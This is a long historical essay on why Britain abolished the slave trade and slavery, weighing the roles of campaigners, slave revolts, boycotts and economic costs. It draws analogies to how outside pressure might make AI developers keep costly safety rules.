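Brown has spoken differently about the likelihood of abolition and of its later spread. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes that led to abolition and emancipation were "very unlikely", given where the world had been in the eighteenth century. When *Asterisk* asked about the later spread of abolition, he said, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent."

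Part of the conflict disappears if each statement is matched to the period it describes. Later in the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the most improbable step was that a movement formed at all. Once one existed, he thought, some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely. So abolition could have been improbable in 1750 and fairly likely by 1800. Some conflict remains, because he applied "very unlikely" to the nineteenth-century changes themselves. The summary that 80,000 Hours published with the interview goes further, and suggests that if he is right, a world where slavery was still widespread in 2023 "isn't so far-fetched". His consistent claim is the narrower one that economic and cultural progress did not make abolition inevitable, which is not enough to derive a probability.

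### What might have happened without the American war

Brown thinks that without the American Revolutionary War, the empire's political elite would have kept saying little about slavery, because it benefited everyone except the enslaved. The colonists had resisted the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea. They would have found any rule from London about their slaves far more threatening, and mainland planters would have strengthened the Caribbean lobby. He allows that Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding on its own.

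Other countries offer a partial test of whether abolition depended on an unusual political moment. MacAskill says that if antislavery had emerged independently among different groups of liberal thinkers, this would be strong evidence for David Eltis's view that liberalism made abolition likely. Three cases look like promising examples.

Several northern American states acted against slavery before the British campaign began. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, and judges in Massachusetts ruled against slavery in 1783. But these states acted during the Revolution, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without it. They also had less to lose. In most northern colonies, Brown estimates, slaves were 5 to 10 per cent of the population, and they did the same kinds of work as poor whites. By contrast, the Quakers of Barbados, who lived among sugar plantations,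 never became significant abolitionists.

Denmark is a possible counterexample, because its government decreed in 1792 that the Danish slave trade would end from 1803, and no mass movement had demanded it. But Danish officials were watching the debate in London and expected Britain to ban the trade soon. They also gave planters ten years to buy more slaves, and slavery in the Danish colonies lasted until 1848. The decree shows that a state with a small slave trade could give it up without a popular campaign, but Denmark might not have acted if Britain had never raised the subject.

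In France, Jacques Pierre Brissot founded an antislavery society after he visited London and met Clarkson, so it was partly a British import. The National Convention abolished slavery in 1794, but only after a slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had forced French officials there to grant freedom. Napoleon restored slavery eight years later.

Each of the three was linked to the American Revolution, the British campaign or both. The end of slavery in the United States is not an independent test either. According to The New York Review of Books, many historians agree that there would have been no Civil War without a strong Anglo-American abolitionist movement. This pattern fits both Brown's account and Eltis's. Countries that shared liberal ideas, and whose people read each other's pamphlets, might well have turned against slavery at about the same time. Historians have only one wave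 of abolition to study, so they cannot easily separate the two explanations.

### The best arguments against Brown

When 80,000 Hours asked Brown for the least bad argument that abolition was inevitable, he said one could argue that the American Revolution made it so. He does not quite believe this, but he partly agrees, because he thinks that after the Revolution nobody could treat slavery as something no one was responsible for. If the argument is right, abolition depended much more on the war than on Clarkson or any other campaigner.

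The movement's persistence also counts against the view that abolition depended on an unusual political moment. An antislavery lobby worked in Britain from 1787 to 1838, and its breakthroughs came from political changes that had little to do with slavery, such as the new ministry after William Pitt's death in 1806 and the Reform Act of 1832. Each change was lucky, but a lobby that keeps going for fifty years will probably get some luck. When Rob Wiblin said in an interview with Brown that this made success look less contingent, Brown agreed. Still, Brown wrote in the London Review of Books in 2021 that the slave owners' skill had blocked emancipation for nearly half a century. Astral Codex Ten concludes from MacAskill's evidence that the abolitionists clearly made slavery end sooner, but that other activists might have taken up the cause if they had faltered.

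A harder problem for Brown is that abolition and the Industrial Revolution began in the same country at about the same time. He says that "the jury is still out" on how they were connected. If he had to defend a long-term cause, he would look at the spread of political power to people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves. The industrialists whom Figueroa and Fouka found voting against slavery in 1833 were wealthy, but they broadly fit this idea because almost none had links to slave ownership. Brown cautions that a wider franchise does not always help, because the United States was a republic and held slaves.

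He is much less persuaded that people become more humane as they grow richer and better educated, since the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He suspects that the abolition campaign itself led to some humane attitudes, such as opposition to flogging in the Royal Navy and support for women's rights. He also doesn't accept that machines would have made slavery pointless. Owners had always used slaves for sex and household service, and rulers had used them as soldiers and officials, so slavery could have survived the mechanisation of farm work.

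Brown's evidence is therefore stronger on the timing of abolition than on whether it would ever have come. The American war helps explain why a movement formed in the 1780s and why it formed in Britain, which would soon have the power to press other countries to follow. Without the war, wider political participation might still have produced a movement over a century or more, though nobody can say when or with what result.

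### The inference for AI safety norms

MacAskill has applied his argument about early choices to AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a few people at a handful of companies are deciding the character of AI models and may be setting precedents for far more capable systems. He was talking about how models behave, so applying his point to developers' safety rules is an inference. If that inference holds, early action may matter a great deal, partly because it takes little effort. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a few court cases in the 1600s might have kept slavery from taking hold in the American colonies, where ending it later took a civil war.

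Engineers who believe that a model is dangerous may be in the position of the many Britons who deplored slavery and did nothing. Brown's account implies that their belief predicts little about what their company will do until acting on it earns respect from people the company depends on, such as customers, recruits or ministers. MacAskill's enthusiasm for activists can make this condition easy to miss. Brown told 80,000 Hours that ideals were not enough and that change had to feel useful "to really important people". By analogy, a forecaster should ask whether a developer that withholds a model gains respect, and whether a rival that releases a similar one loses any.

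AI developers who call each other reckless just to win customers may still establish recklessness as a fault, much as British and American polemicists did with slavery when they attacked each other over it and neither side intended to end it.

A developer can also earn moral capital by publishing a safety policy, which takes as little sacrifice as petitioning did. That reputation will help sustain a burdensome rule only if the developer would lose it by breaking the rule.

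## The view that slave revolts and mass protest forced abolition

Brown asked why people who benefited from slavery turned against it. Other historians start with the enslaved, and argue that Parliament gave way to pressure more than to conscience, because repeated slave revolts and continued protest in Britain made slavery look more dangerous to keep than to end. Eric Williams, better known for the decline thesis, also took this view of 1833. He thought the only choice left by then was between "emancipation from above, or emancipation from below".

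### Saint-Domingue

In August 1791 slaves rose on the northern plain of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, and burned its plantations. The colony held about half a million slaves and produced more sugar than any other. Led by the former slave Toussaint Louverture and then by Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the rebels defeated Spanish, British and French armies and declared independence in 1804. In *The Black Jacobins* (1938), the Trinidadian historian C. L. R. James thought the sugar estates had prepared them for this, because people who worked in gangs of hundreds, much like factory workers, could also organise in large numbers. He gave the crowds of revolutionary Paris some credit for the French decree of 1794 that abolished slavery, but held that the slaves had already won their freedom by fighting.

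At first the revolt did little harm to British slavery. It ruined British planters' main competitor and raised the price of sugar, and defenders of the slave trade blamed the bloodshed on abolitionist agitation. James also argued that Prime Minister William Pitt had favoured abolition partly because British ships supplied Saint-Domingue with slaves, and that he lost interest once the revolt gave Britain a chance to seize the colony.

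Slave revolts later changed how people in Britain judged the risk of keeping slaves. *Slave Rebellions in the Discourse of British Anti-Slavery* (Matthews, 2002) traces this change through the abolitionists' speeches and papers. In 1804 Henry Brougham, later one of their leaders in Parliament, warned that Haiti was an example to the slaves of Jamaica. In 1823 Thomas Fowell Buxton asked MPs to imagine a slave in the Jamaican mountains looking towards an island where 800,000 black people were free. Wilberforce had deplored Haiti's "wild licentiousness" in 1807, but by 1824 he blamed the violence there on French politicians who had granted rights one month and withdrawn them the next.

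Planters lived in fear of revolt, Matthews finds, but they counted it among the ordinary risks of the business and thought strict policing would contain it, provided nobody in Britain raised the slaves' hopes. Abolitionists answered that an owner lost a rebel slave whether the revolt succeeded or the rebel died. They pointed out that planters who threatened to leave the empire, as the Americans had, could not hold their estates for a week without British troops. Fear of their slaves therefore weakened the planters' position against Parliament.

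### Demerara, 1823

In May 1823 the government promised milder treatment of slaves, including limits on flogging. Slaves in Demerara, now part of Guyana, heard that Parliament had freed them and that their masters were hiding the law. In August about 10,000 of them rebelled, mostly without violence, and soldiers and militia killed at least 200. A court martial condemned the missionary John Smith for his supposed part in the revolt, and he died in prison. Walvin explains that Britons came to see such repression as the persecution of fellow Christians.

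The government at first retreated. In March 1824 the Foreign Secretary, George Canning, told the Commons that the government would impose its reforms only on Trinidad, which it ruled directly. He gave the revolt and the planters' hostility as the reasons. Buxton protested that ministers had promised reforms for a whole archipelago and were now limiting them to a single island. Wilberforce argued that retreat was more dangerous, because slaves who had expected help from Parliament would now try to free themselves. Yet he still asked only for modest reforms, such as religious teaching and an end to the flogging of women.

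The historian Michael Craton concludes from episodes like this that revolts were counterproductive. He notes that after a rising in Barbados in 1816, the abolitionists thought it best to "rest on their oars". Matthews accepts that the abolitionists condemned the violence and that governments tended to back away from reform when slaves rebelled. But she shows that the campaigners also used each revolt, and the brutality with which colonists put it down, as new evidence against slavery.

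### Jamaica, 1831–32

The largest slave revolt in the British Caribbean began in Jamaica just after Christmas 1831. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned a strike for wages, but it became a revolt that up to 60,000 of the island's 300,000 slaves joined. They burned more than a hundred properties and caused over £1 million in damage. Fourteen white people died, troops and militia killed about 200 rebels, and the courts executed more than 300 people. White mobs wrecked Baptist chapels, and missionaries who had fled the island toured Britain in late 1832 calling for immediate emancipation.

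This time Parliament moved towards emancipation instead of retreating. In May 1832 Buxton asked the Commons for a committee on ending slavery, and told members that if they did not grant slaves freedom, the slaves would take it by war. One of the committee's two main tasks was to judge whether withholding freedom was more dangerous than granting it. A year later the Colonial Secretary, Edward Stanley, introduced the government's plan for emancipation and gave three reasons for it: the danger of a slave war, the immorality of slavery and the defiance of the colonists.

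Stanley's reasons are better evidence than the abolitionists' warnings. Abolitionists had a motive to stress the danger of revolt, since fear for the colonies might persuade MPs whom sympathy had not. Stanley was a minister whose first draft had ignored almost everything the abolitionists asked for, yet he still gave revolt as one of his reasons.

The threat of rebellion also helped the slave owners. When Joseph Sturge complained that a firmer stand would have denied them compensation, Buxton replied that without compensation there would have been no law, and that a rebellion would have ended slavery instead. He accepted the payment to secure a peaceful settlement.

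### How much the revolts explain

The historian William Green called the Jamaican revolt, not the campaign in Britain, the decisive factor in emancipation. The order of events makes that hard to establish. In May 1830, well before the revolt, younger members of the Anti-Slavery Society overruled their leaders and voted to demand freedom for all newborn slaves. The Reform Act changed the composition of the Commons in the same year that news of the revolt arrived. Emancipation might have come without the revolt, though probably later.

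The revolts were also linked to the campaign. The risings in Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica all followed debates in London, and the rebels often believed that king or Parliament was on their side. Slaves had rebelled for generations before anyone in Britain organised on their behalf, and a major Jamaican revolt in 1760 led only to tighter controls. In 1832, by contrast, a campaign that had already drafted its demand could present the latest Jamaican revolt as proof that slavery was unsafe.

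In her thesis, Matthews argues that several causes ended slavery and that the theory of self-liberation overstates one of them. Writing in *History Today* alongside Walvin and Radburn, she goes further and says the revolts provided the material that persuaded Parliament. Her evidence supports the thesis better than the article, because it records what abolitionists argued but only occasionally why other MPs voted as they did.

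### The sugar boycott of 1791–92

In 1791, after the Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade, the pamphleteer William Fox proposed that people act without Parliament by giving up West Indian sugar and rum. He calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week would prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. The arithmetic was rough, but it gave readers, most of whom would never see a plantation, the sense of personal responsibility that Haskell thought necessary.

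Thomas Clarkson toured the country during the sugar boycott and later estimated that 300,000 people had joined, about 3 per cent of the population. He wanted the boycott to succeed and extrapolated the figure from his travel notes, and no national sales records exist to check it. Some grocers reported selling a third or a half less sugar. Clarkson described the participants as rich and poor, Anglicans and Dissenters. Women were especially important because they managed household purchases, and the boycott let them act politically when they could not vote.

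Planters probably lost little money from the sugar boycott. The revolt in Saint-Domingue had cut the world's sugar supply, so prices rose despite the boycott, and merchants could sell on the Continent what British households refused. The boycott probably did more to spread the abolitionist cause than to hurt planters. In April 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but it had also received hundreds of petitions, and nobody can separate their effect from the boycott's.

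The boycott faded soon afterwards. The House of Lords stalled the measure, which left abstainers with no prospect of succeeding soon. The reaction against the French Revolution also hurt the boycott, especially after Britain went to war with France in 1793. Abstainers had to renew their sacrifice every day, whereas petitioners only had to sign once.

Campaigners revived the boycott of slave-grown sugar in the 1820s, when the Leicester abolitionist Elizabeth Heyrick urged people to refuse it until slavery ended. The Anti-Slavery Society set up a subcommittee in 1824 to promote sugar grown by free workers, and Sturge opened a depot for it in London. Import duties put this sugar at a disadvantage. According to Matthews, by 1821 importers paid 45 shillings in duty on a hundredweight of white sugar from the East Indies but 30 shillings on the West Indian kind. Several prominent supporters of free-grown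 sugar traded with the East Indies, so they stood to gain if it sold.

### Anderson on power and moral judgment

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a general explanation of why such pressure was necessary. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that people with power over others tend to think arrangements that suit them are fair. They can impose their rules on people who have little choice but to comply, and then take the compliance for consent. More argument rarely corrects the mistake, because they judge the argument with the same bias.

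Slaveholders, for example, claimed in many books that slaves were happier than free workers in the North, and Anderson thinks many of them believed it. The best evidence against the claim was that a steady stream of slaves fled north, while no free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Opponents of slavery could be biased too. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted equal rights for women at once, but proposed to free slaves over several decades so that owners would not face ruin. He admitted that slavery violated the slaves' rights, and Anderson concludes that he found delay tolerable because the victims were black.

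Her remedy is contention, her term for all the ways people reject a rule and disrupt its normal working, from escapes and broken tools to boycotts and mass petitions. She insists that it "has to come from below". She compares it to the blind trial in medicine. Each corrects a known bias, which gives more reason to trust the conclusion but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

The slave-owning MPs in Figueroa and Fouka's study fit Anderson's account of bias well. So does John Newton, the slave-ship captain who wrote "Amazing Grace". *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, the University of Bath's summary of a lecture by Anderson, notes that Newton was devout while he traded in slaves and looked back in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

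An obvious objection is that Anderson draws a very broad conclusion from few cases. Her 2015 paper on moral bias relies mainly on the American debate over slavery. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) discusses Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people's disputes over the terms of their work helped shape what freedom meant. But all three cases belong to the same wave of abolition, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated cases would.

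Anderson's theory also fails to predict some reforms. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and later laws protected young children, without organised resistance from either group. Anderson could reasonably answer that campaigners contested this treatment on their behalf, but she would then have to give up the claim that pressure must come from the victims. She could still make the weaker claim that powerful people seldom correct themselves until somebody puts pressure on them.

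### Schliesser's criticism of MacAskill

If that is right, a history of abolition that focuses on moral pioneers leaves out much of what made them effective. This is why Schliesser complains that MacAskill gives little weight to revolution, war and payments to slave owners. He observes that MacAskill singles out Benjamin Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, Dessalines, John Brown or Abraham Lincoln, and that the Haitian revolution appears mostly in the endnotes. Slave revolts matter in the book mainly because they encourage or hinder changes of opinion. Schliesser also objects that MacAskill treats political violence as uniformly bad. He agrees that the world needs peaceful moral pioneers, but thinks it needs other people as well.

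MacAskill acknowledges that a full history would cover the countless acts of resistance by enslaved people, but he wants to explain what was surprising. In his account, slaves resisted in many societies, but a successful abolitionist campaign followed only in Britain, so resistance alone cannot explain the difference.

This is a good reason for leaving revolts out of an explanation of how the movement began, but not of why it won. Resistance was not constant, since no slave revolt before Haiti's had created an independent state and no earlier rising in the British Caribbean had been as large as Jamaica's. MacAskill's approach also understates the sacrifice that change required. Lay risked ridicule and expulsion from his community, while hundreds of Jamaicans were hanged.

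### Who could put pressure on AI developers

By analogy, AI developers will keep a safety rule that works against their interests when people outside the company can make dropping it worse for them. If Anderson is right, good intentions inside the company would not be enough, because managers who stand to gain from a release may sincerely conclude that a test is too cautious or a threshold out of date, and colleagues with the same stake are unlikely to correct them.

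It is harder to say who the outsiders would be for AI. Planters depended on the labour of the people they harmed, who could stop work or burn the crop. People whom a future model might injure have no such power over its developer. Most do not know they are among them, and some have not been born. Others would have to act for them, as British campaigners did for slaves who could not petition Parliament. But those campaigners could point to revolts that had already happened, while advocates for future victims have to rely on forecasts, which a developer can dispute.

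Skilled staff have some of the leverage that enslaved workers had, because a developer cannot easily replace them if they refuse to work on a release. But they are insiders who often own shares in the company, so they may have the same bias they would need to correct. People harmed by existing models don't have this conflict and can take a developer to court. Their cases may not protect the rules that matter most, since a lawsuit over bad medical advice gives a company little reason to keep testing whether its models help people make biological weapons. Governments could impose the heaviest penalties by fining developers or blocking releases. Customers could leave, but the sugar boycott suggests that they would soon return unless a comparable product cost no more.

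A serious accident might give all these groups more influence, though perhaps not immediately. Developers could blame the researchers who had publicised a flaw, much as planters blamed abolitionists for the revolts. Ministers might retreat, as Canning did in 1824. The Jamaican case suggests that an accident is most likely to strengthen a safety rule if campaigners have already drafted the rule and won support for it.

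## What abolition cost Britain and who paid

Williams's explanation holds only if the slave colonies were losing their value. If they were still worth keeping, economic interest alone cannot explain why Parliament acted against them. The trade figures suggest that Britain gave up something valuable, but the best-known estimate of the cost is less reliable than it appears.

### What the colonies were worth in 1807

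Trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies grew sharply in both directions from the early 1780s to the end of the century, according to figures in Drescher's *Econocide* that Davis summarised in The New York Review of Books. Kaufmann and Pape, whose figures come partly from Drescher, find that the West Indian share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07. That share began its long decline well after Parliament had abolished the slave trade. In 1805–06 West Indian sugar alone was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income.

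In the years before the ban, British ships carried 52 per cent of transported slaves and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. By 1850 the sugar share had fallen to 15 per cent. Output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while output in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. Most of the lost share came from rivals' growth. If British output had held steady while everyone else's grew that fast, the British share would still have dropped below 30 per cent.

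That growth shows how much demand British planters could have met with more workers. On most sugar islands deaths outnumbered births, so without new captives the slave population shrank between 1807 and 1834, by 10.8 per cent in Jamaica and 25.3 per cent in the newer sugar colonies. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until emancipation. The steepest losses came after apprenticeship ended in 1838.

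The 55 per cent share overstates Britain's natural advantage, because revolution had ruined its largest competitor, Saint-Domingue, and its navy had seized most of France's overseas possessions. Cuba and Brazil might have narrowed Britain's lead even if Parliament had done nothing.

### Ryden and Carrington on overproduction

Planters could do badly even while the sugar trade was large. In *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001), David Ryden points out that both Williams and Drescher relied on London sugar prices. Those prices rose in wartime because shipping became more expensive and government borrowing fed inflation, so they are a poor guide to what planters earned. Ryden instead collected the prices at which estates sold sugar in Jamaica, mostly in the parish of Westmoreland, and adjusted them for inflation. The real price fell by more than 40 per cent between 1795 and 1807. He found no improvement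 in farming that could have cut costs by as much. If Carrington is right that supplies had also become more expensive since the American war, that would have reduced planters' profits further.

Ryden's starting date makes the fall in prices look steeper, because the revolt in Saint-Domingue had pushed them up in the 1790s. He accepts that British trade with the West Indies was at its height in 1807, and that a long fall in prices does not prove that estates were failing.

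Ryden's evidence is more persuasive about politics. According to sehepunkte's review of his later book, *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition, 1783-1807* (2009), the planters' London lobby responded to a collapse in prices in 1806 by demanding subsidies. British consumers already paid more for sugar than the French did, and taxpayers bore heavy costs for the colonies. Lord Grenville could now tell the House of Lords that planters were buying more slaves to grow sugar nobody needed. The reviewer finds this account plausible but notes that it depends on inferring what speakers left unsaid, and that the economic argument played little part in the Commons.

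Drescher and Ryden can both be right, because the colonies' value to Britain, measured by trade volumes, could stay high while low local prices cut planters' earnings. Those low prices benefited anyone who bought sugar. The glut was also temporary, since rival producers kept expanding for decades. Parliament gave up a valuable industry when its owners were in trouble and its value was easy to doubt.

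### An estimate of the total

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The last column of this section's table follows their account of which groups lost.

| Source of loss | Per cent of national income a year | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 | Taxpayers |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 | Taxpayers |
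| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Taxpayers |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Slave merchants and their suppliers |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Manufacturers and merchants |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Manufacturers and merchants |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23 | Shipowners |
| Dearer sugar | 0.24 | Consumers |
| **Sum of the rows** | **1.95** | |
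| **Total as printed** | **1.78** | |

The rows add up to 1.95, and the printed total is correct only without the 0.17 for West African exports. Kaufmann and Pape may have excluded that row to avoid counting the same goods twice, because slave traders bought their captives with British exports. They may instead have left it out by mistake. The table's only stated source is "Kaufmann and Pape 1999", which their list of references omits, so a reader cannot trace how they arrived at each figure.

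Naval and diplomatic work and compensation together account for 0.14 percentage points, about 8 per cent of the printed total. The rest is lost trade and dearer sugar, apart from the customs revenue. Writers often repeat the total as if it were the cost of the patrols. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), for example, puts the average cost of the campaign against the slave trade to Brazil at 2 per cent of national income a year.

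The two spending figures are consistent with other evidence. The £20 million in compensation was about 5 per cent of one year's national income, or 0.08 per cent a year when spread over sixty years. Davis reports that Britain spent some £12 million on suppression between 1816 and 1865. If national income was about £400 million, as the compensation figures imply, that is roughly 0.06 per cent a year.

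Kaufmann and Pape compare their total with modern foreign aid. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in aid that did not oblige the recipient to buy the donor's goods. But aid is government spending, while most of the British total is business that private firms lost. Britain's spending alone was 0.14 per cent, lower than the aid average.

The table leaves out the roughly 5,000 British deaths, most from disease, and the diplomatic damage. The campaign caused war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853, and a quarrel with France over the right to search ships. Kaufmann and Pape think the quarrel pushed Britain into an alliance with Russia that it would have preferred to avoid.

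### Would Britain have earned the money otherwise?

The figures for lost trade compare what happened with a hypothetical world in which Britain kept trading in slaves. In that world, planters keep buying Africans, no revolt or foreign competitor disrupts the trade, and British firms have no other use for their ships and capital that is nearly as profitable.

The last assumption is the weakest. A merchant who left the slave trade could send his ships elsewhere, so he lost only the difference between the two profits, not his whole turnover. The row labels do not indicate whether Kaufmann and Pape allowed for this. Some firms hardly left the trade. Davis, drawing on Eltis, notes that British capital, credit, insurance and manufactured goods helped make the illegal traffic to Cuba and Brazil profitable, so a factory that lost customers in Jamaica could still sell cloth that was used to buy slaves.

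Eltis also estimated that if the British slave trade had stayed open, slavers would have carried at least 250,000 more Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1830. That would have made the whole traffic about a quarter larger. Foreign ships took over much of the business that British slavers lost.

The table's figure for dearer sugar seems to count only the eleven years from 1835 to 1846, although Kaufmann and Pape say Britons also paid extra before and after. They report that protecting British colonial sugar from slave-grown competition cost consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year in those eleven years. With national income at £400 million, that alone averages about 0.24 per cent a year over the full sixty years, which matches the table. The sum was also disputed at the time. In 1846 defenders of the duties put the whole sacrifice at £24 million, less than half of what eleven years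 at £5 million would come to.

In *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*, Absell (2025) studied the effects of Parliament's move to equalise duties on foreign and colonial sugar. Between emancipation and the Act, the duty averaged 288 per cent of the price for foreign sugar and 72 per cent for colonial sugar. West Indian supply fell by an average of 26 per cent after apprenticeship ended, and prices reached a twenty-year high. Absell estimates that the cuts in duty raised sugar consumption by 31 to 43 per cent, and that more than half of the benefit to consumers came from trade with Cuba and Brazil. Losses in the British West Indies left the overall gain close to zero.

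Absell's result suggests that much of what consumers overpaid had gone to colonial producers, many of whom lived in Britain. Some of the overpayment was therefore a transfer within Britain rather than a loss to the nation. But the study measures the effect of a tariff, not how cheap British sugar would have been if planters had still been able to import slaves. Eltis thought that consumers would then have paid considerably less for sugar, coffee and cotton goods.

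These problems cast more doubt on the size of the loss than on whether there was one. The 1.78 per cent figure is probably better read as the value of the business Britain gave up than as the income it lost, which may have been much smaller.

Britons at the time knew that abolition would be expensive, because its opponents constantly told them so. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 while acknowledging that they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1806 even Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, replaced a well-known defender of the West Indian interest with an MP who favoured abolition.

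### The £20 million

Compensation was a small part of the sixty-year total, but when Parliament voted for it, it equalled about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual tax income, according to *The Compensation Agency Business* (Bennett and Anson, 2025). The government borrowed £15 million from a syndicate led by the financiers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and paid the other £5 million in government stock. MPs expected compensation to require a 4 per cent rise in all taxes for ten years, but Britain spread the cost over a much longer period. The Tax Justice Network (2020), a campaign group, cites a Treasury statement that taxpayers finished paying off the debt in 2015.

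Leon-Ablan describes three main groups among the more than 25,000 slave owners. Many were small owners, often widows or heirs, who held a few people and hired them out to plantations. Others owned large estates and had become prominent in British society. The third group were merchants and bankers, mostly in London, who had taken over slaves when planters failed to repay loans. More than 150 London merchants and 30 banks appear in the compensation records, either as claimants or as agents for others. Owners also received up to six more years of unpaid labour through apprenticeship.

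Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could legitimately own a person. Working-class radicals objected to paying rich planters out of their own taxes. Kaufmann and Pape explain that Parliament approved the payment anyway, largely because the upper classes still dominated Parliament and did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment.

*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the payment to slave owners as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition. The planters could not have stopped the Act by themselves, since they had only 12 to 19 committed supporters in the Commons in 1833. But many MPs who cared little for slavery felt strongly about the property principle, which Buxton had conceded by 1823, ten years before the Act. Leon-Ablan adds that emancipation needed the cooperation of colonial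 officials, and that the prospect of payment made it less likely that a colony such as Jamaica would declare independence first.

It therefore seems very unlikely that Parliament would have passed an Act without any compensation in 1833, though a later Parliament might have. The amount was more negotiable. In 1825 the Anti-Slavery Society had estimated that compensation could reach £33.6 million, and during the 1833 negotiations the government changed both the size of its offer and whether it would be a loan or a grant. Owners might have accepted less than they received, but nobody tested how much less.

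### A nation's costs and a company's

Britain could afford abolition more easily because the people who decided on it bore only a small part of the cost. Taxpayers, shoppers and exporters each lost a little, while planters and slave merchants lost far more but were few in number. Kaufmann and Pape think costly moral programmes are more likely to pass when they do not change the balance of economic power at home.

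An AI developer that keeps a voluntary safety rule is in almost the opposite position, though this is an inference from the British figures that no historian of abolition has drawn. If a company withholds a model, its own investors and staff lose the income, and they also have the most influence over whether it keeps the rule. The same loss is also much harder to bear when it falls on a small group. Britain as a whole could tolerate losing 1.78 per cent of national income, but if that loss had fallen on the West Indian sugar industry alone, it would have taken more than two-fifths of the value of the industry's production.

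People may stop paying a cost even when it is widely shared. Higher sugar prices were among the most widely shared costs of antislavery, at about a penny a pound by one estimate in the 1846 debate, yet Parliament still abandoned the duties that kept out cheap slave-grown sugar. Users of AI might likewise tolerate a cost for safety testing hidden in their taxes more readily than a higher price or a slower product.

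A government could spread a developer's loss among taxpayers by paying for safety tests or compensating the developer for withholding a model. The British precedent suggests that this would make a safety rule easier to pass, but that the money might go to the companies creating the danger.

A law that binds every developer would share the burden differently, because no domestic rival could profit from one company's restraint. Foreign rivals still could, as Cuban and Brazilian planters profited from Britain's. The Sheffield cutlers came closer than most to accepting a loss of their own, but they asked Parliament to end the trade for everyone, including competing cutlers.

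## How a committed minority got governments to act

Sheffield's cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though slave traders bought their goods, but the town had no MP of its own until 1832. In Parliament, Wilberforce could rely on only about thirty members of the Commons, whom opponents mockingly called the Saints, and a handful of bishops in the Lords. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the planters could rely on 20 to 36 members before 1807. Neither group could win without the hundreds of MPs who had no firm view, so the Saints had to give those MPs and the ministers who led them some other reason to act.

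### The petitions

The first attempt failed when the Commons dismissed outright a Quaker petition against the slave trade in 1783 (Morgan 2010, *Ending the Slave Trade*). The London committee of 1787 chose its demand more carefully, attacking only the trade and not slavery itself. Clarkson later explained that Parliament had an undoubted right to regulate commerce, but that its right to interfere inside the colonies was open to question. The narrower demand also let campaigners avoid the charge of meddling with property. But they refused to compromise on ending the trade. When the Commons first debated abolition in 1789, the Whig leader Charles James Fox said that merely regulating the trade would be like the "regulation of robbery and restriction of murder" (quoted in Stamatov).

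Kaufmann and Pape give these figures for the main petition drives:

| Year | Petitions | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 102 | Probably over 60,000 | A temporary Act to regulate slave ships |
| 1791–92 | 519 | About 390,000 | The Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the Lords did not agree |
| 1814 | – | 750,000 | Britain pressed other powers to end the trade, with little success |
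| 1833 | 5,020 | Nearly 1.5 million | Parliament passed the emancipation Act |

The number of signatures on the petitions of 1791–92 equalled nearly a fifth of the country's adult male population. People noticed at the time that more Britons had signed them than had voted for the Parliament that received them. According to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*, the committee also sent every MP and peer a plan of the slave ship *Brooks*, which showed the 16 inches of space allotted to each captive.

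Dissenters did nearly all the organising and supplied nearly all the money, but for decades they stayed in the background. Many of their sects avoided politics, and conservatives knew that Dissenters wanted other reforms. Anglicans such as Clarkson and Wilberforce made the cause look safer. Wilberforce was a layman who had sat in the Commons since his early twenties, though Kaufmann and Pape mistakenly call him a minister of the Church.

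### Fourteen years of delay

Opponents first used parliamentary procedure to delay abolition. In 1789 the Commons asked for more evidence and then adjourned the question. A select committee took over the hearings in 1790, and an early general election interrupted business that summer, according to Carey's *William Wilberforce (1759-1833)*. In April 1792, after the second wave of petitions, the Commons voted by nearly three to one to end the trade gradually. MPs eventually set 1 January 1796 as the end date, according to Buckley's *The British Army's African Recruitment Policy, 1790-1807*.

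The word "gradual" came from Henry Dundas, a senior minister who had wanted to wait until 1800. *Henry Dundas* (Mullen, 2021) presents him as a "great delayer" of abolition. But he admitted that the slave trade was incompatible with British justice and humanity. His position was typical, according to *The Royal Navy, the British Atlantic Empire and the Abolition* (Petley, 2015). Defenders of the trade lost the moral argument early and did better with a practical one about national security. They argued that merchant ships trained the sailors the navy needed in wartime, that West Indian commerce employed many of those ships, and that the plantations needed slaves.

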